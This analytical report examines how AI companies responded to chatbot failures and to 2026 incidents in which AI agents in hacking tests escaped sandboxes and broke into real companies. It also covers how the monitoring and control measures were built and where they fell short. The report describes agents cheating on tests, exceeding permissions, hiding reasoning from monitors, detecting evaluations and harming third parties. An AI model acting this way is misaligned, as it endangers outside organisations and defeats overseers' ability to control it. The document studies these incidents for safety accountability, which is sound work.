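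The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the family had asked for parental controls, mandatory age verification and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's plan included only the parental controls. The company decided to pass some conversations to its slower reasoning models, which follow safety rules more consistently, rather than end them.

Some of this would have happened without the lawsuit. OpenAI said in September that it had begun building features for families earlier in the year. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) provides stronger evidence, noting that the documentation for GPT-5, released weeks before the lawsuit, had already mentioned work on better tests for mental distress. That work may have been a response to April's failure, since OpenAI had promised in May to pay more attention to people who use ChatGPT for personal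 advice. The lawsuit did affect the timing. The company had planned to say more after its next major update, but decided that recent cases made it important to speak sooner. Because the lawsuit was public from the start, the dates don't show how much of OpenAI's response was its own search for a remedy and how much was a reaction to publicity.

The clearest commitment of resources is experts' time. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave advice, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). If each had worked 40 hours at $200 an hour, OpenAI would have paid about $1.4 million, a small sum for a company with 700 million weekly users.

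The extra compute may also have cost little. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, or about a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But only about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. Adding messages with signs of psychosis, mania or heightened emotional attachment brings the total to at most 0.09%. If OpenAI sent all of these messages to a model that used ten times as much compute, its compute for answering messages would rise by less than 1%. False alarms would add to this, since the company accepts some of them to catch real cases, but the increase could still be small relative to its budget.

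Using a standard it wrote itself, OpenAI estimated that its October model gave unsatisfactory responses 65 to 80% less often than the August version of GPT-5 in several kinds of sensitive conversation. Clinicians who judged difficult conversations found 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

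OpenAI began with remedies closely tied to the failure, working on crisis resources, alerts to parents and the thresholds at which filters block a response. It then extended this work to mania, psychosis and emotional reliance, and built tests for long conversations. By May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it had also developed "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. This widening search is roughly what Cyert and March would expect. But the remedies did not address one cause alleged in the lawsuit, that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market, because none of them makes the company release models more slowly.

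OpenAI's published results are good evidence that it was still working on the problem nine months after the lawsuit. In October 2025 it reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. In May 2026 it reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. A score above 95% cannot rise by half, so the second test must have been harder or different. The results therefore don't show how much safer ChatGPT had become since October.

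The company also had regular reminders. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes parental controls as still in use that February, and says that a court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California. The plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Safety at a coal mine declines as people forget a death there, but a company facing a series of lawsuits has little chance to forget. OpenAI may therefore have kept its safety measures more because of the lawsuits than because a lab remembers a failure for long without reminders.

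### Grok fails twice

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers questions publicly on his social network X. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, and that the update stayed live for 16 hours. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

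Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI had already made Grok's system prompt public after a failure in May, when the chatbot denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Publication lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, but it did not prevent the failure two months later. These remedies were closely tied to the failures, since both came from the instructions Grok received. Restructuring the system may have been a more fundamental change, but xAI gave few details.

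xAI's staffing suggests that little changed after July. For most of 2025, its AI safety team had only two or three people, while similar teams at rivals had dozens, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Devin Kim, a former engineer, claims in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026).

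In December 2025, xAI built Grok's image editor into X, and users began asking it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group extrapolated the second figure from 101 images in a random sample, so chance alone could make it about 20% too high or too low.

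People at Musk's companies had known about the danger for months. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images. One worker had often seen undressing requests since the spring and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In June, a post on X about the problem drew more than 27 million views. If xAI had started looking for a remedy when it learned of the problem, it would have acted by the summer. It tightened the rules in January, while newspapers were covering the scandal and regulators in several countries were investigating. Outside pressure explains that timing better than the failure prediction does.

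Musk may not have regarded Grok's behaviour as a failure. He was tracking "user active seconds", a measure of how long people talked to the chatbot, and he wanted Grok to climb the app rankings. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. Shortly before the scandal, he told staff he was unhappy with the restrictions on Grok's image generator, a source told CNN (Gold, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*). If growth is the goal managers watch, performance feedback theory predicts little change after a scandal that brings in users. The case therefore fits the theory quite well but contradicts the prediction that safety failures lead to safety investment.

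xAI's January remedies were partial. The company first limited image generation to paying users. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on 14 January xAI announced that nobody, including paying users, could use the Grok account on X to edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Gizmodo noted that different rules applied to people who opened Grok directly instead of tagging it in a post, and some restrictions applied only in places where such images are illegal.

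Nine Reuters journalists then uploaded photographs of themselves and asked Grok to sexualise them. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, according to dev.ua. Some of the new blocks may not have been working yet, but Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported on 3 February that the problem continued.

In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting explicit fake images of famous women, and xAI removed the images WIRED had found, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Deleting reported images is a very local remedy. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

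European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports so far mentions Grok as a risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle, who has studied the reports, argues that the law required X to include Grok.

Adler told CNN that a system can check whether images show children and respond more cautiously, but that this slows replies, takes more computation and sometimes blocks harmless requests. The best evidence that xAI was willing to spend more on safety is that it advertised new safety jobs after the scandal and tried to recruit for its AI safety team. The team was so small that even a few hires would have been a large proportional increase.

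### Who was left to do the work?

If lessons fade at AI labs as they did at NASA, safety teams should shrink or lose standing in the years after a failure. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI. In early 2026, it disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Panda (2026) reports in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* that the company called this a "routine reorganisation".

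That explanation is plausible. The team promoted OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and it had existed for less than 18 months. Its end is only weak evidence that the company did less to make ChatGPT safe. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist but left within about six months. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left, which is more of a concern because his job more directly involved the models. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes both exits as part of a wider clear-out of senior staff, including the chief revenue officer, before an expected IPO.

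At xAI, three senior people responsible for product safety, safety training and model behaviour announced their departures shortly before the image scandal, so the new job adverts may have been partly an attempt to replace them. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026, by which time half of the 12 founders had gone, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said that some of the recent departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". Former employees described colleagues who had lost faith in the company over its sexual content and lack of safety standards, and one said there was "zero safety whatsoever" (The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration* quotes both sides). Ba thanked Musk in a friendly farewell.

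Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic also resigned publicly in the same month. AI researchers change jobs often, so a few publicised resignations don't show that safety teams were losing people faster than other teams. A better measure would be how many safety staff each lab had before and after, and how much authority they had over releases.

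Some safeguards can also outlast the people who made them. NASA's redesigned booster joint survived the cuts that weakened the agency's safety office, and a test that runs automatically before every product launch could also survive a reorganisation. The rule that testers' doubts can stop a launch is more likely to be lost, because it depends on someone senior enough to insist on it.

### What the companies gave up

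| Failure | Main response | Known cost | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | Limit of five questions per conversation | Long conversations, briefly | Microsoft allowed 30 by June |
| Gemini, February 2024 | No pictures of people | About six months without the feature | Google began restoring it in August |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Rollback and new launch rules | About a day of work and the update's improvements | OpenAI added more behaviour tests, with no known blocked launch |
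| ChatGPT and the Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | Parental controls and retraining | Time of over 170 clinicians | OpenAI was adding safeguards nine months later |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Code changes and a published prompt | None known | A larger failure followed within six months |
| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Partial blocks and safety job adverts | None known | Journalists still found such images in June |

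Only two of the six cases show a commitment that lasted more than a few weeks and that an outsider can quantify: Google's six months without a feature and the clinicians who worked with OpenAI. The other four show only a rule, a feature or a statement. xAI's recruitment might count as a third if the company published how many people it hired. None of the six cases includes a figure for money or compute, so it is unclear whether safety's share of the budget rose, even in the two stronger cases.

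These six cases all drew publicity, which makes them a poor sample of chatbot failures. Publicity gives a company a reason to respond, so the cases probably exaggerate how often labs react to failures, and they leave out any costly repair that a company made quietly. Publicity also favours visible remedies such as parental controls over less visible ones that may protect more teenagers, such as a better reward signal.

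## What did OpenAI do after its models broke into Hugging Face?

The chatbot failures did companies little harm that an outsider can measure. A break-in in July 2026 did OpenAI more harm, and the company published detailed dates and a few figures about it. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were trying to cheat by finding the answers to their test questions.

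Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The models also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials.

### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI could have acted earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's longer technical report describe what staff knew at each point:

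| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a shared server as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to agents in a hacking test | Nothing, because on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
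| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken over the shared server | Hacking tests, for about two days |
| 19–20 July | Agents had broken into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face | Much of OpenAI's frontier research, some of it for weeks |

OpenAI treated the July outage as an ordinary security problem. Staff rebuilt the server, replaced the exposed credentials and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. As Cyert and March would expect, OpenAI had stopped searching for a fix before anyone knew whether this one worked. The leaders handling the outage did not know that agents had been using the server to communicate, although another OpenAI team had seen an agent do so in May.

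The agents broke the same rules in May as in July, but in July they harmed another company. Until then, staff could regard each event as a nuisance, much as NASA treated its lucky escapes as successes. A hacking test may also make it easier to mistake a serious event for a nuisance, since the people running the test expect to see hacking.

This supports the failure prediction, but OpenAI responded strongly only once the harm was too large to explain away. So a researcher who counted every incident from May onwards would find three with little or no response and one with a huge response.

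Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. It asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, for an independent analysis, but only of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June, the handling of the outage and everything OpenAI gave up afterwards. OpenAI's account of what it gave up deserves more suspicion than its account of the missed warnings, which it had little reason to invent because they embarrassed it.

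### The first two days

A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. About five and a half hours later, staff began stopping the hacking tests. On 20 July they connected the activity to Hugging Face, told the company, blocked the test throughout OpenAI and shut down the service that runs code during training. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

So OpenAI took its first measures before anyone outside could have criticised it for the break-in. But Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and once OpenAI told Hugging Face who was responsible, the news was bound to come out. Fear of publicity may therefore have played a part even on 20 July. Still, engineers who find an intruder in their company's systems have reason to stop it even without the threat of publicity.

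OpenAI's motives for the larger sacrifices are harder to separate because it made them under public scrutiny. Axios reported that the Alabama attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the last week of August. OpenAI had announced its main pauses by 18 August, so the subpoena did not cause them, though the company may have expected legal trouble.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, requested $100 million worth of compute to build defences against such attacks. OpenAI's August posts about its response do not mention providing it.

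### A second reason to slow down

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company's Preparedness Framework, its written plan for handling dangerous capabilities, defines this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

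Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, so this was a separate reason for caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its other posts give enough detail to sort most of the company's measures by cause. Several concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the lab rewards good results.

| Measure | Trigger | Published indication of the cost |
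|---|---|---|
| Stopping research work in which models could run code or use tools with internet access | Break-in | A "sharp decline" in training compute |
| Shutting down the main research model responsible and models derived from it | Break-in | None |
| Pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Break-in | Two weeks |
| Monitoring all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Break-in | Roughly 20% of the inference compute covered |
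| Extending that monitoring to every other use of Astra with tools | Astra finding | Roughly 20% of the inference compute covered |
| Pausing Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra finding | 59.2% less compute for Astra-class models within a week |
| Holding back the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Moving staff to security, safety and alignment | Both | None |

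The measures of 7 August are a good example of foresight, because OpenAI took them after a worrying test result and did not need a failure to prompt them. OpenAI had first published the framework in December 2023, more than two years earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

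The break-in probably still affected how OpenAI applied the rule. "Cannot rule out" is a judgement, and people who have just spent three weeks dealing with a break-in may make it more readily. A model from the same family as Astra, with different later training, had also gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July. OpenAI had already begun to build stricter environments and broader monitoring, so it could extend them to Astra with less work than starting from nothing.

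The held run is the hardest item to classify. OpenAI attributes the hold to the break-in, the Astra finding and rapid progress in its research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the reporter Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz, who quotes Heath in his newsletter thezvi, thinks this misalignment may have been the main reason. If he is right, OpenAI was again responding to bad results, but these came from its own tests of models that had not yet harmed anyone.

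### Where did the computing power go?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that more computing power for other models offset most of the reduction under the Astra restrictions. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that the total allocation fell by about 2%, while Astra's share dropped from about a quarter to about a tenth. If Astra's earlier allocation was 1 unit, it lost 0.592 units, and other models gained 85% of that, about 0.503 units. For that gain to be a 17.2% increase, the other models must have had about 2.93 units before. The total therefore went from 3.93 to 3.84 units.

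So OpenAI traded some progress on Astra for progress on other models. Its overall loss depends on how useful the substitute work was. Researchers presumably preferred Astra, or they would have been using the other models already, but some of what they learned may carry over to later models.

Even the 59.2% figure requires careful interpretation, because most of Astra's allocation between 20 July and 6 August had gone to runs that tested the new safety and security measures. Some of the fall after 7 August may therefore reflect less safety testing rather than forgone capability.

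OpenAI probably gave up more in the shutdown of 20 July. It reports a sharp drop in the compute it used for reinforcement learning while teams moved their work into more secure environments, but gives no percentage. It also says that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That is plausible, because its researchers suddenly couldn't run code in the usual way, but without a figure nobody can compare it with what other labs gave up.

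The episode gives the slack prediction little support. OpenAI had the money and computing power for broader monitoring in June but did not extend monitoring to these tests. By late July, its resources can't have changed much, but it knew more about the danger. The restrictions on Astra then freed some compute, which is slack of a sort, and researchers used it for other work. OpenAI does not report how much of it went to safety work, though it gave safety and alignment projects priority in moving to the new environments.

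### What the 20% is a share of

The monitoring system first uses detectors that need little compute to inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) it produces. It passes anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

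OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as "the inference compute being monitored", which is the compute the monitored models use to produce output. The percentage varies a lot from one kind of work to another.

That is much less than 20% of OpenAI's total compute. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for research, and its monitors cover 30 of them. Monitoring adds 20% of those 30, or 6 units, which is just under 6% of the new total of 106. If the monitors cover 10 units, monitoring adds 2. OpenAI has not published how much of its work the monitors cover, so outsiders can't convert the 20% into a share of its total compute. Even for a single reinforcement learning run, the share is below 20%, because the 20% applies only to inference, when the model attempts tasks, and updating the model afterwards also takes compute.

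The 20% measures the resources used to run a safeguard, so it also shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's 6%, which is safety research as a share of research and development compute. It is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute, which covered research on controlling future AI.

Before the break-in, OpenAI already monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, so the extra spending on that work is less than the full 20%. But spending on monitoring the tests that led to the break-in rose from nothing. Growth doesn't explain that rise, because a growing company that hadn't changed its practices would have run more unmonitored tests.

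The cost also rises with the amount of work OpenAI monitors, so growth alone won't shrink it as a share of that work. This is the clearest case of safety investment, in the sense used here, among the things OpenAI did that summer.

### Was the problem research or coverage?

OpenAI had good monitors before July, but it says they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

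That estimate makes the old monitors look slightly better than they were, because OpenAI tested a system it had improved after the break-in specifically to spot the kinds of behaviour involved. Still, evidence from other existing safeguards supports the same conclusion. Models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in a later version of the hacking test when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. A second product safeguard, in which another model reviews risky actions, would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. OpenAI had left such protections off to measure the models' full capabilities.

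So the main shortfall in this incident was in coverage. OpenAI had done the research and paid for the tools but did not use them on some of its riskiest work. Anthropic's bioweapon filters had the same weakness, since they worked but did not cover its contractors. A lab can raise its spending on safety research for years without closing such a gap, and a count of papers or researchers would not show it.

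Wider coverage alone wouldn't have been enough, because on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm and the staff who answered it let the test continue. OpenAI has since been writing clearer rules about which events staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules take very little compute and could matter more than the 20%, provided that whoever is on call is willing to stop an expensive experiment.

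OpenAI had dealt with a misaligned model before. A LessWrong forum post, *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praises the company for temporarily taking an internal model offline while it built new safeguards. The lessons from that episode evidently did not reach everyone who ran hacking tests.

Research may be the bigger problem next time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI has seen this mainly in such tests, and found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. But if models keep getting harder to monitor, the same 20% will provide less protection.

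### How far did OpenAI look for remedies?

OpenAI's first remedies were close to the failure, in the sense that they changed the same system to guard against the same kind of harm. Within days, OpenAI had blocked the hacking test, removed the shared server from the research environment and restricted internet access. It then applied its existing monitors to evaluations.

Over the next few weeks, OpenAI staff reviewed old training runs and found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing their surroundings, and that this behaviour had become more common as training went on. They also found that the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Agents stuck on an apparently impossible task had kept trying increasingly reckless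 things.

OpenAI is therefore changing how it trains models. It rewards them for recognising a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely, and it is teaching them to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority over them. These changes affect future models in work well beyond hacking tests, and they address a cause of the break-in that better security would not have fixed. Holding the run was a response even further removed from the break-in, because the run was for a future model that had not done anything wrong.

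All this counts against a strict version of the local-search prediction. But while OpenAI searched widely for causes, it mostly chose familiar remedies, as Cyert and March expected. OpenAI says in its technical report that many of the methods were in development well before the incident and that it is now applying them more widely.

OpenAI does not appear to have considered making its models worse at hacking. The company argues that defenders need models that are good at hacking and should get them before attackers do. Whether or not that argument is right, it rules out the remedy that would have cost OpenAI the most.

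### Astra's release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the finding about its hacking ability. Work on it had resumed gradually, as teams met the new rules. Some lower-risk training had restarted by late August, according to the news site Forkast, which also quotes Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of alignment, as saying "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

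OpenAI did change several things first. It encrypted Astra's stored weights (the numbers that make up the model) and isolated its workloads more strictly. It required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and then allowed only restricted use for an initial period. It also extended its misalignment monitoring to all tool-using work Astra does for customers, "with significant compute cost". The company gives no figure, but customers could well use far more compute than the research tests, so this may be the most expensive measure.

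Astra also behaved better than its predecessor, Sol, in OpenAI's tests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged it about half as often for serious misbehaviour. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

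The pressure prediction is hard to judge from this. Altman said in August that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum", and OpenAI did slow its most important model while rivals were free to carry on. A lab that always put speed first would not have done that. But the delay was short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. Every extra week would therefore have kept a very expensive model off the market. OpenAI had not publicly committed to a release date, so it is impossible to say how much of the 27 days was delay.

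### The second pause

An incident in September was a better test of whether the lesson lasted. One of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

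In late May, OpenAI continued training after a team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Four months later, it stopped its most advanced training after a similar event with no reported victim. This is the strongest evidence in this case that OpenAI's aspiration level had changed, because it responded differently to similar events. Public attention since July may have made managers more cautious, and the models were more capable by then. But a company that had gone back to its old standard would have fixed the error and continued training.

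The September incident also shows that OpenAI's first remedies fell short. OpenAI had spent August restricting internet access, but a model still got around the restrictions. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that frontier models may no longer use the internet at all during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the replacement as an "offline world". Cyert and March would expect this wider second search after a disappointing first one. The change also has a lasting drawback, since models can no longer practise on the live web while they train.

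It is less clear what happened to the big run that OpenAI put on hold in the summer. The company said on 23 October that it had resumed training its most advanced models, but BNN Bloomberg's account does not identify the runs, so the held one may or may not be among them. The hold may have been the largest sacrifice OpenAI made, but its size depends on whether the company postponed the run for ten weeks, redesigned it or abandoned it.

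OpenAI also reviewed its models' past activity that autumn and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. That number partly reflects a more thorough search, so it doesn't mean that the agents had become more dangerous since July. In October, according to BNN Bloomberg, METR and Redwood reported flaws that could have let agents avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. On 2 November, OpenAI announced another round of security testing, this time with researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral.

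OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes isolated research environments, alignment tests, close monitoring and incident response as the company's normal way of working. The safeguards had by then lasted about four months, during which a second incident and several outside reviews kept attention on them. At the coal mines and at NASA, the effect of an accident took at least two years to fade, so it is too early to tell whether OpenAI will keep paying for its monitors after a year or two without a break-in.

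## How did other labs respond to the 2026 break-ins?

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other companies' systems during hacking tests in 2026. The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents all happened in tests that an outside company, Irregular, had built or run. Setup errors left the tests connected to the internet instead of sealed off. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026), a log of such cases, lists an incident of this kind at OpenAI too, separate from the Hugging Face break-in. The technical cause was much the same each time, so the labs' responses are easier to compare than the responses to the chatbot failures.

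### What the models did

In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's models got into real organisations' systems in four incidents:

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
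- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

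The Information reported that Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into one company and changed its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*.

Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials found in a public repository in the other two. It reportedly took no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real.

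The models may have stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic reran its research model from various points in the incident, the model usually kept attacking. Gemini stopped three times, which is better evidence than a single stop, but a model that stops only half the time would still stop three times in a row one time in eight.

### Who went looking?

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own test records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it managed to reach had noticed them.

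Spot checks would probably have missed the three incidents, which came from six test runs out of 141,006. Someone who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Even Anthropic's search missed the January incident, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

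Meta and Google probably learned of their incidents because of Anthropic's search. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and an Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that all the affected labs had heard about it by the end of the month. When Meta and Google confirmed their incidents, neither mentioned searching its own records. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google therefore probably came to light because OpenAI disclosed its own.

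On 21 July, Anthropic had no known break-ins and compared well with OpenAI. It still stopped its tests and started searching for break-ins, although a lab that judged itself against its peers should have relaxed. Anthropic seems to have learned from another firm's failure, as the freight railroads and coal mines did. The order of events also differed from the theory's usual one, in which a shortfall leads to a search, because Anthropic found its shortfall by searching.

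Fear could also explain the behaviour. A lab that suspects it has the same problem as a rival will want to find it before a victim or a journalist does. The dates don't show whether the motive was fear or curiosity about a shared danger, but they do rule out publicity about Anthropic's own incidents as the cause, because nobody outside the company knew about them yet.

OpenAI's disclosure did not make everyone more careful. Four days later, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began hacking tests in which it deliberately gave the models internet access. Across 122 attempts from 25 to 28 July, it counted 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet, most of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried unsuccessfully to trick the maintainers of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, and used a second fake account to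 vouch for it.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's first remedies addressed the failure directly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company built a monitor that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the model can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person. It also wrote rules for outside testers, who should have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test starts and check that the task can be solved. Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Anthropic's old prompts had falsely told Claude that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to think the real companies were simulated.

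Anthropic then went further than Irregular's mistake required. For several weeks, it paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for its unreleased models while it built a similar monitor for them. Most of this training had restarted by 31 August, but some environments were still awaiting human review. Anthropic did not publish how much compute the pause affected, so outsiders cannot compare its scale with that of OpenAI's two-week pause.

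Anthropic also reported moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and pausing most new product features. The break-ins did not cause this move, which began in early April, more than three months before Anthropic knew about any of them. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) describes it alongside the training pauses, which makes it look like part of the response. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer. If each engineer spent three months on the work, the total was about 37 years, the largest commitment of staff Anthropic has quantified.

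Anthropic invested heavily in the April effort, but the effort did not properly cover evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. OpenAI's monitors had the same gap. Anthropic set its own computing clusters to block outgoing internet traffic by default, and it believes the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

The later search of transcripts may have been cheap by comparison. Anthropic doesn't give the cost, but if Claude used 10 cents of compute to review each of the 9.2 million transcripts, the total would be about $920,000. Josh You's estimate for the third quarter implies that Anthropic spends more than that on compute every 15 minutes.

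### Why did Anthropic say it need not pause?

On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that it would not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its own training.

In terms of performance feedback theory, Anthropic may have considered its results still good enough, or it may have thought pausing wouldn't fix the cause of the break-ins.

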